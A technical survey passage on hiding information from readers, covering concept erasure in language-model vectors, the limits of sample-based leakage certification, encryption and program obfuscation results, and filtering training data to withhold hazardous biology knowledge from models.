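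Two later methods, FaRM and KRaM, draw on rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits it takes to describe data to a given precision. They train a network to spread out the vectors within each group, so that the vectors no longer cluster by group. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* objects that these methods learn invertible functions, which remove no information, and that training makes the functions only nearly non-invertible. Its own method, LEOPARD, is a projection that discards whole directions, chosen so that the groups' distributions match as closely as possible in the directions that remain.

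### Measuring dependence with HSIC

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence. If Z and A are independent, then f(Z) and g(A) have zero covariance for any functions f and g. HSIC adds up the squared covariances over a long, possibly infinite, list of such functions. The list depends on the kernel, a formula that scores how similar two releases are.

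For two equally common groups, HSIC can take a simple form:

HSIC = (W − B)/4,

where W is the average similarity of two releases drawn independently from the same group, and B is the average for two releases from different groups. (This scores two labels as 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.) In the earlier example of the reader that multiplies, the release is one of four equally likely points, (±1, ±1), and A is the product of the coordinates. Two possible kernels give these similarities:

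| Pair of points | Same A? | Linear kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Opposite corners | Yes | −2 | 0.135 |
| Neighbouring corners | No | 0 | 0.368 |

With the linear kernel, W and B are both 0, so HSIC is 0 even though Z determines A. With the Gaussian kernel, W is 0.568 and B is 0.368, so HSIC is 0.05. A kernel is called characteristic if HSIC is 0 only when the two variables are independent. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the linear one detects only differences between the groups' means, which LEACE already removes. With the same kernel, LEOPARD's measure of mismatch between two groups equals the square root of HSIC up to a constant factor, so the two methods have the same target.

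A small positive HSIC doesn't imply that little information remains. If we divide both coordinates in the example by 100, HSIC becomes about 40 million times smaller, but A is as easy to read as before. Methods based on HSIC therefore rescale the vectors before measuring it.

Even an HSIC of exactly zero implies independence only if it is calculated from the true distribution. Training minimises an estimate from a sample, and often replaces the infinite list of functions with a few thousand random ones to save time. If the estimate reaches zero, those functions have the same averages across groups in that sample, but A may still be detectable with other functions or in people outside the sample.

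### Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder

In each round of Obliviator, a network lowers the HSIC between the release and A while keeping the HSIC between the release and the original data high. If task labels are available, it preserves dependence on those too. The method then looks for functions of the release that have no covariance with A but strong covariance with the data, and their outputs become the input for the next round.

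*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a simpler design, a conditional autoencoder. An encoder turns X into Z, and a decoder reconstructs X from Z and A. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between Z and A. Since the decoder receives A separately, Z doesn't need to carry it.

They also prove a theorem about the ideal case. They assume that A and a hidden variable U, which stands for everything else about the data, together determine X. U must be independent of A, and different combinations of U and A must give different values of X. All the variables are discrete, and the encoder isn't random. If Z is independent of A and the decoder reconstructs X exactly, then

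I(X;Z) = H(X|A) = H(U).

The release therefore reaches the ceiling on what any perfectly hiding release can keep, because Z and A together determine X.

The assumptions are restrictive. X must determine A, so the groups can't overlap. U must also have the same distribution in every group, so the groups' distributions must be permutations of each other, as in the easy case for perfect erasure functions.

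In real data, U and A are usually not independent. People's professions, for example, correlate with their gender. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually made one coordinate of U depend more on A. A neural network trained to predict A from the release stayed at chance throughout. As the dependence grew, the release lost more of that coordinate but kept the other two almost intact.

The theorem's conditions also concern only the amount of information, not what that information is useful for. The earlier release that merged *king* with *actress* and *actor* with *queen* meets them, although nobody can tell from that release alone whether a word refers to royalty or to the theatre.

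Simai and colleagues prove that small reconstruction errors cause only small errors in recovering U, provided that U depends smoothly on X once A is known. This limits how much useful information is lost. The result holds whether or not Z is independent of A, so it doesn't limit how much the release leaks about A.

### Results on Bias in Bios

Researchers have tested most of these methods on Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short online biographies. The labels give each person's gender, the property to hide, and one of 28 professions, which the release should preserve. BERT turned the biographies into vectors.

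| Method | Accuracy on gender (%) | Accuracy on profession (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 |

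Always guessing "male" is right about 54% of the time, and always guessing the most common profession about 30%. The last three rows come from Simai and colleagues. The others come from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, which used weaker readers, so small differences between the two sets mean little. The autoencoder's lead is too large to dismiss for that reason, especially since the autoencoder did not use the profession labels.

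The autoencoder also kept more than Obliviator on vectors from other language models:

| Model | Accuracy on gender (%) | Profession, autoencoder (%) | Profession, Obliviator (%) | Profession, unaltered vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 | Not given |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57 | 76 | 50–70 | 85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63 | 81 | 66–74 | 83 |

In the Llama comparison, erasure was far from complete, since readers still identified gender 63% of the time. Simai and colleagues measured leakage by the best of three readers, each a network with five hidden layers. But they trained each method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, so a typical run may do worse.

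Obliviator's original tests used ten readers per release: three neural networks and seven support vector machines, which draw curved boundaries between groups. After erasure with Obliviator, the most accurate reader scored about chance on Bias in Bios and on two sets of tweets. After the best competing method, the most accurate reader was still 8 to 14 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues call the loss of profession accuracy on DeepSeek vectors mild when Obliviator uses the profession labels. In the later comparison, profession accuracy fell from 85% before erasure to about 70%, even with the better version of Obliviator.

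### How usefulness falls as erasure proceeds

The last few points of leakage are the hardest to remove. After 200 passes through the BERT data, the autoencoder had reduced gender accuracy from 99% to 60.4%, while profession accuracy had fallen by only about 4 points, to 76.3%. Another 300 passes reduced gender accuracy to 54.7% but lowered profession accuracy by a further 4 points. Obliviator shows a similar pattern in running time. On a version of BERT already trained to predict professions, it took over an hour to reduce gender accuracy to chance, and about 97% of that time was spent getting from 63% to chance.

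The cost also depends on how strongly the task correlates with the property. Akbari and colleagues hid race while trying to preserve whether a tweet was happy or sad. (The race labels are guesses based on dialect.) They varied the share of happy tweets in African-American English from 50% to 80%, and did the reverse for sad tweets. The table gives accuracy on sentiment at different stages of erasure:

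| Accuracy on race (%) | 50% share | 60% share | 70% share | 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 75 | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65 | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55 | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

When race and sentiment are uncorrelated, hiding race lowers sentiment accuracy by less than a point, but with an 80/20 mix the drop is almost 15 points. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of HSIC. The base-rate bound may be another cause. If happy and sad tweets are equally common and the test data have the same 80/20 mix, sentiment predictions from a release that hides race perfectly can be at most 70% accurate.

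### Moving vectors only where data already lie

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to reduce the damage to other information. They assume that a model's vectors lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that the damage comes from moving vectors off this surface. Their method trains a small network to predict A and finds the direction in which moving each vector would most change the prediction. It then finds the vector's nearest neighbours among the unaltered vectors and keeps only the part of that direction along which the neighbours vary. It moves the vector a short step in the resulting direction and repeats. The best version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and another linear step that removes the largest difference between the groups' covariances.

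The text experiments covered 13 language models and three properties: gender, safety and sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Each method could lower accuracy on one other chosen attribute by at most 3 points. Within that limit, MANCE++ brought a fresh reader to within half a point of chance in 32 of 39 cases, compared with 13 for Obliviator and 11 for a version of MANCE++ that could move vectors in any direction. For gender in Bias in Bios, where profession accuracy could fall by at most 5 points, MANCE++ succeeded for 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator for none.

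These tests were less severe than those of Simai and colleagues. The reader was a small network trained on 7,200 examples and tested on 2,400, so the standard error of its accuracy is about one percentage point. For each case, Avitan and colleagues reported the round of erasure whose result was closest to chance, which favours results that look perfect by luck. They describe their results as measurements under a fixed test, not guarantees that nobody could recover the property.

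### What does a failed reader prove?

Testing a release with trained readers can prove that it leaks but can't certify that it doesn't, since a reader may fail only because it was hard to train. In one of Akbari and colleagues' experiments, neural networks did no better than chance at identifying gender from a release, although a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. With fewer dimensions, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine.

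In an even clearer example, Simai and colleagues applied MiMiC, a method that matches the groups' means and covariances, to a language model's internal vectors to make its text less toxic. Fresh readers' accuracy at identifying toxic prompts fell from 86.8% on the original vectors to 71.3% on the altered ones. But MiMiC is invertible, so it had removed no information. Someone who knew the formula could undo it, which raised readers' accuracy to 84.9%.

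Results can also depend on the test, and different tests can rank methods differently. After the autoencoder had hidden race in tweets, a neural network identified it 52.9% of the time and a classifier that looks up the most similar examples identified it 57.3% of the time, where chance was about 50%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the gender labels to someone who has the altered vectors. By this measure FaRM hid gender better than LEOPARD, although readers predicted gender more accurately after FaRM.

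Testing for dependence directly avoids relying on particular readers. Simai and colleagues calculated HSIC on tweets held out from training, then shuffled the race labels 500 times and recalculated it after each shuffle. They rejected independence if the real labels gave a higher value than about 95% of the shuffles. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each size. A release that was truly independent of race would fail about one test in 20.

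| Sample size | Rejections before erasure | After erasure, first tweet data set | After erasure, second tweet data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 13 | 10 |

The autoencoder greatly reduced the dependence but did not eliminate it. If each test had used only 1,000 tweets, the release would have appeared to hide race perfectly.

### Why a sample can't certify every release

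Larger samples don't solve the problem in general. Suppose the release is a random 64-bit string, and a fixed table, filled in by coin tosses, assigns a gender to every possible string. Anyone with the table can read each person's gender from the release. But in a sample of a million people, the chance that any string appears twice is about 1 in 37 million. Without repeats, the sample looks exactly like one in which each person's gender is an independent coin toss, so no test that uses only the sample can distinguish the two cases.

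A test can rule out such cases only under assumptions about the release or the reader. For example, a low HSIC limits what any reader can learn using smoothly varying functions, even a reader nobody has tested. The function in the 64-bit table isn't smooth, so a low HSIC hardly limits what a reader can learn with it. Akbari and colleagues call a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure an open problem. The autoencoder theorem doesn't certify success either, because it assumes independence.

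Issa and colleagues calculate how many samples it takes to estimate maximal leakage, which covers every property of X. Let m be the number of possible values of X, k the number of possible outputs, and θ the smallest probability of any value of X that can occur. For a fixed accuracy, and ignoring constant factors, they prove that

- no method can always succeed with fewer than k/(θ · log k) samples, when k is large
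- k · log m/θ samples are enough.

Maximal leakage is hard to estimate from a sample when X has rare values, because it counts them as much as common ones. Suppose a release prints "alarm" for one value of X that occurs once in a million cases, and prints nothing otherwise. Its maximal leakage is 1 bit. But a sample of 100,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing no alarm, and would then look the same as a sample from a release that leaks nothing. Without a known lower bound on how rare the values of X can be, no sample size is always enough.

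Even when θ is known, guaranteeing an accurate estimate can take a very large number of samples. If X has 1,000 equally likely values and Z has 1,000 possible outputs, the formula from Issa and colleagues guarantees an estimate within about 0.14 bits, with 95% confidence, from roughly 13 billion samples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the vectors in these experiments have far more than 1,000 possible values. Issa and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer systems they can analyse mathematically.

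### Certifying a small release

A publisher can certify a release against every reader by limiting it to a small set of values whose frequencies can be counted. Suppose an encoder, however it was trained, assigns each biography one of 28 codes, and the publisher releases only the code. The publisher can then count how often each code occurs for men and for women in biographies not used for training. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest advantage any reader can have.

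The test portion of Bias in Bios contains about 50,000 biographies of each gender, enough to estimate the distance with an average error of at most 2.3 percentage points. If the two genders are equally common, the estimated accuracy of the best possible reader is off by about 1.2 points. The certificate holds only if the publisher fixes the encoder before counting, future biographies come from the same population, and readers have no side information. A more detailed release needs proportionally more data. Certifying a million codes with the same precision would require nearly two billion biographies of each gender.

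## Can computational hardness hide what information theory cannot?

A release can determine a property and still hide it from readers who don't have enough computing time to work it out. Encryption relies on this. A ciphertext, the encrypted form of a message, usually contains almost all the information in the message, but in practice nobody without the key can extract it. Obfuscation is meant to do something similar for programs that everyone can run.

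### Keys as long as the message

Suppose a sender uses a secret key K to turn a message M into a ciphertext E. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a key with at least as much entropy as the message. Perfect secrecy means that H(M|E) = H(M), and since the recipient can decrypt E with the key, H(M|E,K) = 0. Therefore

H(M) = H(M|E) ≤ H(M,K|E) = H(K|E) + H(M|E,K) = H(K|E) ≤ H(K).

The one-time pad achieves this minimum when every message of a given length is equally likely. Accepting slightly less than perfect secrecy hardly lowers the minimum. Dodis and Smith (2004), in *Entropic Security and the Encryption of High Entropy Messages*, point out that if the ciphertext may reveal ε bits about the message, the same argument still gives H(K) ≥ H(M) − ε.

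### Readers with limited time

Everyday encryption uses keys much shorter than the message. With a 256-bit key, a ciphertext has at most 2²⁵⁶ possible decryptions, so if the message is a million random bits, the ciphertext reveals at least 999,744 bits about it. But trying every key would take more than 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion keys per second.

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, aimed for encryption that gives an adversary no information about the message M. When keys are short, mutual information can't express this aim, just as it can't express guardedness. They used semantic security instead. It requires that, for any distribution of messages and any function f, an efficient reader who sees the ciphertext can predict f(M) only negligibly better than someone who doesn't. A reader is efficient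 if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key length.

Goldwasser and Micali proved that this is equivalent to the simpler condition that no efficient reader can tell the encryptions of any two messages apart. Suppose a reader's program predicts f(M) from the ciphertext. Someone without the ciphertext could run the same program on an encryption of a string of zeros. If the program did noticeably worse, its performance would distinguish encryptions of the real message from encryptions of zeros.

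Semantic security also covers only a limited class of readers, but it is much more robust than a guarantee against linear readers, because running two efficient programs in sequence is still efficient. Further processing of the ciphertext therefore cannot break the guarantee unless that processing is inefficient.

However, semantic security with short keys depends on certain problems being hard to solve. It would be impossible if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Particular schemes could fail even if P ≠ NP. Contreras, Aslam and Levitt (2026), in *Worries swirl that encryption could be compromised. How urgent is the problem?*, describe growing concern that standard encryption methods could soon be undermined. Someone can store a ciphertext today and wait for a better attack, though this would not work against a one-time pad.

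### Short keys for unpredictable messages

A short key can also protect a message from readers with unlimited time if the message is hard enough to guess. Russell and Wang introduced this idea, called entropic security, and Dodis and Smith strengthened it. In their version, a scheme is secure if seeing the ciphertext raises a reader's chance of predicting any function of the message by at most ε whenever the message has at least t bits of min-entropy.

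For an n-bit message, Dodis and Smith's best scheme needs a key of about n − t + 2·log₂(1/ε) bits, and they prove that every scheme needs more than n − t. In one very simple scheme of theirs, the sender picks a random n-bit string i, multiplies the key by i in a finite field with 2ⁿ elements, adds the product to the message, and sends the result with i.

The ciphertext still carries a lot of information about the message. Suppose the message is a million random bits and the key has 40 bits. A reader with the ciphertext knows that the message is one of its 2⁴⁰ possible decryptions, whereas any list of that size made beforehand would almost certainly have missed the message. This is consistent with entropic security, which covers only functions chosen before seeing the ciphertext, such as whether the message contains an even number of ones. Entropic security also limits only the difference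 between the chances of guessing correctly with and without the ciphertext, not their ratio. The chance of guessing the whole message rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to at least 2⁻⁴⁰, so the maximal leakage is nearly a million bits even though the difference is tiny.

The table compares the three guarantees for a message of a million bits, with ε set to about one in a million for entropic security.

| Guarantee | Readers it covers | Approximate key length |
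|---|---|---|
| Perfect secrecy | All | 1,000,000 bits |
| Semantic security | Efficient ones | Typically 128 to 256 bits |
| Entropic security | All for whom the message has at least 999,000 bits of min-entropy | 1,040 bits |

Side information can remove the protection of entropic security. A message has only 1 bit of min-entropy for a reader who has narrowed it down to two equally likely candidates. Protecting the message from every such reader brings back the need for a key about as long as the message.

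### Programs that anyone can run

With any kind of encryption, the ciphertext is useless to a reader without the key. Obfuscation is more ambitious because it should let every reader run the released program without understanding how it works. Here X is the original program, Z is the obfuscated one, and A is some fact about X. To provide the required utility, Z must compute the same function as X.

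*On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2005) gives the example of Alice, who wants her assistant Bob to decrypt her messages about travel but no others. She could give him a program that contains her secret key, decrypts any message, and prints it only if it begins with "subject:travel". This is safe only if Bob can't extract the key from the program.

Software companies have long scrambled their code to make it harder to follow. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compares these methods to the Caesar cipher because people regularly break them. Researchers wanted a method whose security they could prove.

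Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper, formalised the goal as a "virtual black box". Someone with black-box access can submit inputs to a program and see its outputs, but can't see its code. An obfuscator O provides a virtual black box if, for every efficient reader R, there is an efficient simulator S with only black-box access to the program P such that

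|P(R(O(P)) = 1) − P(S = 1)| is negligible.

R and S each output a single bit, such as a guess about whether P has some property. Barak and colleagues chose this weak requirement because stronger ones fail for trivial reasons. For example, anyone with the obfuscated program can output a working copy of P, but someone with only black-box access usually can't.

The obfuscated program also must not be vastly larger than the original. Otherwise, the publisher could release a table of all the original's outputs, which reveals nothing that queries don't. For a program with 128-bit inputs, this table would have 2¹²⁸ rows.

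### The vault and the tester

Barak and colleagues prove that no obfuscator can provide a virtual black box for every program. Their proof starts with two programs, which we can call the vault and the tester. Both contain the same two random 128-bit strings, α and β.

- The vault prints β if its input is α, and prints 128 zeros otherwise.
- The tester takes another program as its input and runs it on α. It prints 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise, and it gives up after a fixed number of steps.

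Suppose the publisher tosses a coin to decide whether to release this vault or an empty one that always prints zeros. Property A is which vault the publisher released.

| | Real vault | Empty vault |
|---|---|---|
| A reader with the code runs the tester on the vault | Gets 1 | Gets 0 |
| A reader with black-box access submits inputs | Almost certainly sees only zeros | Almost certainly sees only zeros |

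(The reader with the code is wrong only if the vault is empty and β happens to be all zeros, which has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸.)

A reader with black-box access would have to guess α to get anything but zeros from the real vault. A trillion guesses would have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of success. Submitting programs to the tester doesn't help either, because a reader who doesn't know β has only a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of writing a program whose output on α matches β.

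The two readers differ because code is a short description of a function, and a reader who has the code can give it to another program. Scrambling the code cannot prevent this, because the tester only needs to run the vault.

### Joining them into one program

So far the publisher has released two programs, but the definition concerns only one. Barak and colleagues combine them into a single program that takes an extra input bit. If the bit is 0, the program runs the vault on the rest of the input, and if the bit is 1, it runs the tester. A reader can make two copies of the obfuscated program, fix the bit at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and give the vault copy to the tester copy as input.

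This works for ordinary programs, which accept inputs of any length, but circuits (networks of logic gates) accept only inputs of a fixed length. Both halves come from the same obfuscated circuit, so the obfuscated vault may be too large for the tester to accept as input.

Barak and colleagues get around this with a tester that never needs to take in the whole vault. It offers three services:

- It supplies the bits of α in encrypted form.
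- It performs logical operations, such as AND, on encrypted bits and returns the encrypted result.
- It checks whether a list of encrypted bits decrypts to β, and if so, it reveals α.

A reader with the vault's code can follow it gate by gate, using the tester to perform each operation on the encrypted bits. The result is an encryption of the vault's output on α. If that output is β, the tester reveals α, and the reader can confirm that the vault is real by running it on α. A reader with black-box access can also use the tester but doesn't know the vault's gates, and the encryption hides α.

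This construction assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Efficient virtual black-box obfuscators are impossible even without this assumption, because such an obfuscator would itself yield a one-way function.

Giving the obfuscator unlimited time doesn't help, because the reader's method works on any program of reasonable size that computes the same function, however the publisher found it. The result also holds if the obfuscator has to hide only one bit. In the 2001 version, Barak and colleagues describe a property that is easy to compute from any program for the function but can't be guessed much better than chance with black-box access. The full version strengthens the result with programs whose entire original code a reader can reconstruct from any working copy.

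### What the theorem leaves open

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", since nobody would normally write a program in which one half tests the other. Their theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a particular useful program may still be safe to obfuscate.

The main positive example is password checkers, programs that answer "yes" to one input and "no" to all others. Goldwasser and Kalai cite constructions by Canetti and Wee that obfuscate these programs under strong assumptions. Programs are also easy to obfuscate if anyone can learn their entire function from a few queries, because there is nothing left to hide.

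Restricting obfuscation to simple circuits doesn't avoid the problem. Under widely believed assumptions, Barak and colleagues build their counterexample from circuits with only a constant number of layers. They also construct encryption and signature schemes that are secure by the usual definitions, but anyone given any program that encrypts or signs with the secret key can extract the key from it. These schemes are contrived too, but they show that a scheme can be secure as a black box and still be unsafe to obfuscate.

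### When the reader has another program

Goldwasser and Kalai argue that more natural programs also become impossible to obfuscate if readers have side information. For example, Bob might receive one program that decrypts Alice's messages about travel and later another that decrypts her messages about recruiting. The definition then has to compare a reader who has the obfuscated program with one who has black-box access, when both have the same side information.

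One of their arguments resembles the harmful hint in Dwork and Naor's theorem. It starts with a program whose outputs look random, such as one that encrypts messages, and a list of its outputs on many inputs. The side information is a second, obfuscated program that reveals a secret bit only when given a short program that reproduces the whole list. An obfuscated version of the original program meets this condition, so anyone who has it can learn the bit. Someone with only black-box access can collect the outputs but can't compress them into a short enough program.

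This argument assumes that the program guarding the secret bit can hide it. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore prove that either no obfuscator works for these guard programs, or none works for any pseudorandom function, secure encryption algorithm or randomised signature algorithm, when the side information may depend on the program.

They also prove a result without this alternative for "filter" programs, which answer a question only if the user supplies a valid proof, such as evidence of identity. Here the side information is chosen independently of the program. If the proofs can encode any problem in NP and the answers come from a pseudorandom function, a secure encryption algorithm or a randomised signature algorithm, no obfuscator provides a virtual black box. The harmful side information can be an obfuscated version of another, randomly chosen filter program. For password checkers, however,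 any obfuscator that works without side information also works with independent side information.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation, that their theorem doesn't rule out. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient reader should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, this hides whether a program calculates x² − 1 directly or as (x − 1)(x + 1).

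This seems to promise very little, but it can hide a secret inside a program. Let G be a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random 128-bit string into 256 bits that no efficient reader can distinguish from truly random ones. Suppose a program prints a secret s if the user enters a password x for which G(x) = y, where y is G of a random password. We can show that its obfuscated version hides s by changing the program in three steps, none of which an efficient reader can detect:

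1. Replace y with 256 truly random bits. A reader who noticed could tell G's outputs from random bits.
2. Replace s with a different secret of the same length. Only 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings are outputs of G, so almost certainly no password now works. The program never prints either secret, so the replacement doesn't change its function.
3. Replace y with G of a random password again.

The final program is the original with a different secret, so an efficient reader without the password can't tell which secret the obfuscated program contains. Anyone with the password can still get the secret by running the program.

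### Can anyone build one?

Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013. For several years, every construction relied on assumptions that researchers had introduced specifically for obfuscation, and codebreakers refuted several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction based entirely on problems with a longer history. It requires four problems to be hard even for readers whose running time grows faster than any fixed power of the key length:

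| Assumption | What must be hard |
|---|---|
| SXDH | A standard problem about powers in two groups that a "pairing" operation connects |
| LWE | Distinguishing linear equations with small errors from random ones |
| LPN | Distinguishing linear equations in which only a few have errors, possibly large ones, from random ones |
| Local pseudorandom generators | Distinguishing the output of some generator from random bits, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits |

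A large quantum computer could break SXDH. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates meant to resist quantum computers, including a 2025 proposal that relies partly on a new variant of LWE.

None of this is practical yet. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Buterin, 2026) estimates that running the more conservative constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A newer method, diamond iO, is far faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less tested assumptions. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) describes another approach, local mixing, which adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles them, and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones. Its security doesn't reduce to any well-studied mathematical problem, so confidence in it would have to come from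 years of failed attacks, as it does for the hash functions in common use.

Such proofs may also have limits. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) concerns proofs that use any successful attack on a scheme, without examining how the attack works, to refute an assumption that an efficient test could check. The argument pairs an attacker that has unlimited time with an efficient imitation that no such proof could distinguish from the original. If a proof worked with the original attacker, it would also work with the imitation, so the assumption would already be false.

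### Readers with unlimited time

Indistinguishability obfuscation can be secure against every reader if the publisher has unlimited time. The publisher can search for the smallest program that computes the function and, if there are several, release the one that comes first alphabetically. Equivalent programs then produce identical releases, so nobody can tell which was the original.

Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, give strong evidence that no efficient obfuscator can achieve this. They consider formulas that combine many simple yes-or-no conditions. Showing a solution is enough to prove that a formula has one, but no one knows how to give a short proof that an arbitrary formula has none.

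A perfect, efficient obfuscator would provide such proofs. Suppose we compare a formula with another of the same size that is known to have no solution. If the first also has none, both formulas are false on every input, so their obfuscated versions must have the same distribution. Some random choices by the obfuscator must then turn both into the same program, and anyone can check this by running the obfuscator with those choices. If the first formula has a solution, the two obfuscated programs compute different functions and can never be identical.

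Goldwasser and Rothblum extend the argument to obfuscators that make the two distributions nearly identical. If such an obfuscator worked efficiently for these formulas, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is an infinite series of classes of increasingly hard problems, and most complexity theorists believe that it doesn't collapse.

This is not an unconditional proof, because if P = NP, finding the smallest equivalent program is efficient. Indistinguishability obfuscation would then be perfect, but it would protect few secrets, since readers could also find passwords efficiently. In *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, Komargodski, Moran and colleagues (2014) prove a kind of converse, that if efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists and some problems in NP are hard enough in the worst case, then one-way functions exist.

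### What every working copy reveals

Indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't specify which facts about a program it hides. Goldwasser and Rothblum address this by defining best-possible obfuscation. It requires that anything an efficient reader can learn from the obfuscated program could also be learned efficiently from any program that computes the same function and is the same size as the original, unobfuscated program.

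For efficient obfuscators, the two definitions are equivalent. Anyone with an equivalent program of the right size can run the obfuscator on it, and the result is indistinguishable from the publisher's release. An efficient reader therefore learns the same things from both. If one equivalent program of that size hides a fact from efficient readers, the obfuscated program hides it too.

An obfuscator cannot hide a fact that efficient readers can extract from every working copy of a program, because the obfuscated program is itself a working copy. This limit applies to anything released in working form, including a model's weights.

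Even the best possible obfuscation may therefore hide very little. Goldwasser and Rothblum illustrate this with ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that read the bits of an input in a fixed order. Each function has a unique smallest diagram, which is easy to compute from any other diagram for the same function. If the release has to be a diagram, the smallest one is a perfect indistinguishability obfuscation, even against readers with unlimited time. But the smallest diagram for a password checker reveals the password, so anyone given any diagram for that checker can easily compute the smallest one and read the password from it.

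The publisher has to change what the program does to hide a fact that every working copy reveals, and occasional errors may not be enough. If one-way functions exist, Barak and colleagues' theorem holds even for obfuscators that guarantee only a high probability of a correct answer on each input.

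## Can a fact be kept from a model by removing it from the training data?

A developer who doesn't want a model to reveal a fact can try removing that fact from the training data. Here the model is the reader, the fact is the property A, the full training text is the data X, and the filtered text is the release Z. By the data-processing inequality, a model trained only on Z can't contain more information about A than Z does. But Z may still contain a lot, because the remaining text can imply a fact even after every explicit statement of it is deleted, just as the other columns in a dataset can predict a person's gender after the gender column is deleted.

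Filtering hides some facts perfectly. If a randomly chosen password appears on one line of the text and nothing else depends on it, deleting that line makes the rest independent of the password. But deleting a mathematical theorem and all its proofs hides nothing from a reader with unlimited time, because the axioms still determine whether the theorem is true. The deletion only forces the reader to find a proof. Most facts that developers want to withhold fall between these two cases.

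### Clues that add up

Suppose the deleted fact is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The remaining text contains 10,000 passing remarks, each independently pointing to the right answer 51% of the time. A single remark gives only about 0.0003 bits of information about the answer, so a filter that checks documents one at a time would find nothing to remove. But a reader who picks the answer most of the remarks point to will be right about 98% of the time.

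Language models can combine evidence in this way. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes five tasks in which researchers fine-tuned (further trained) models on examples that implied a fact but never stated it. For instance, the distances from an unnamed city to several known cities are enough to identify it. The models could then state the fact and combine it with what they already knew, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, so a newer model may be able to infer a fact from text that an older model could not.

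In some cases, models learned the fact through training even though they could not infer it from training examples placed in their prompts. A developer therefore can't check a filtered text just by showing parts of it to a model and asking what they reveal. But the researchers built the training data around the hidden facts, so the results don't indicate how often a model would infer a fact from clues scattered across millions of unrelated documents.

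*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a finding that models trained to behave in a particular way could describe that behaviour when asked. It also cites evidence that models absorbed more from sources that other training examples supported than from sources those examples contradicted. Planting false statements among the clues may therefore fail if the rest of the text contradicts them.

### Filtering biology out of the training text

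*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers wanted to keep the models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge.

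The filters used a list of 6,178 technical terms that another model had extracted from specialist papers. The "strong" filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept any of these documents that a second model classified as harmless, so it removed only 5%.

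| Accuracy (%) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, choosing among four listed answers | 42.97 | 35.37 | 33.99 |
| Biology, scoring each answer separately | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05 | 55.53 | 57.88 |

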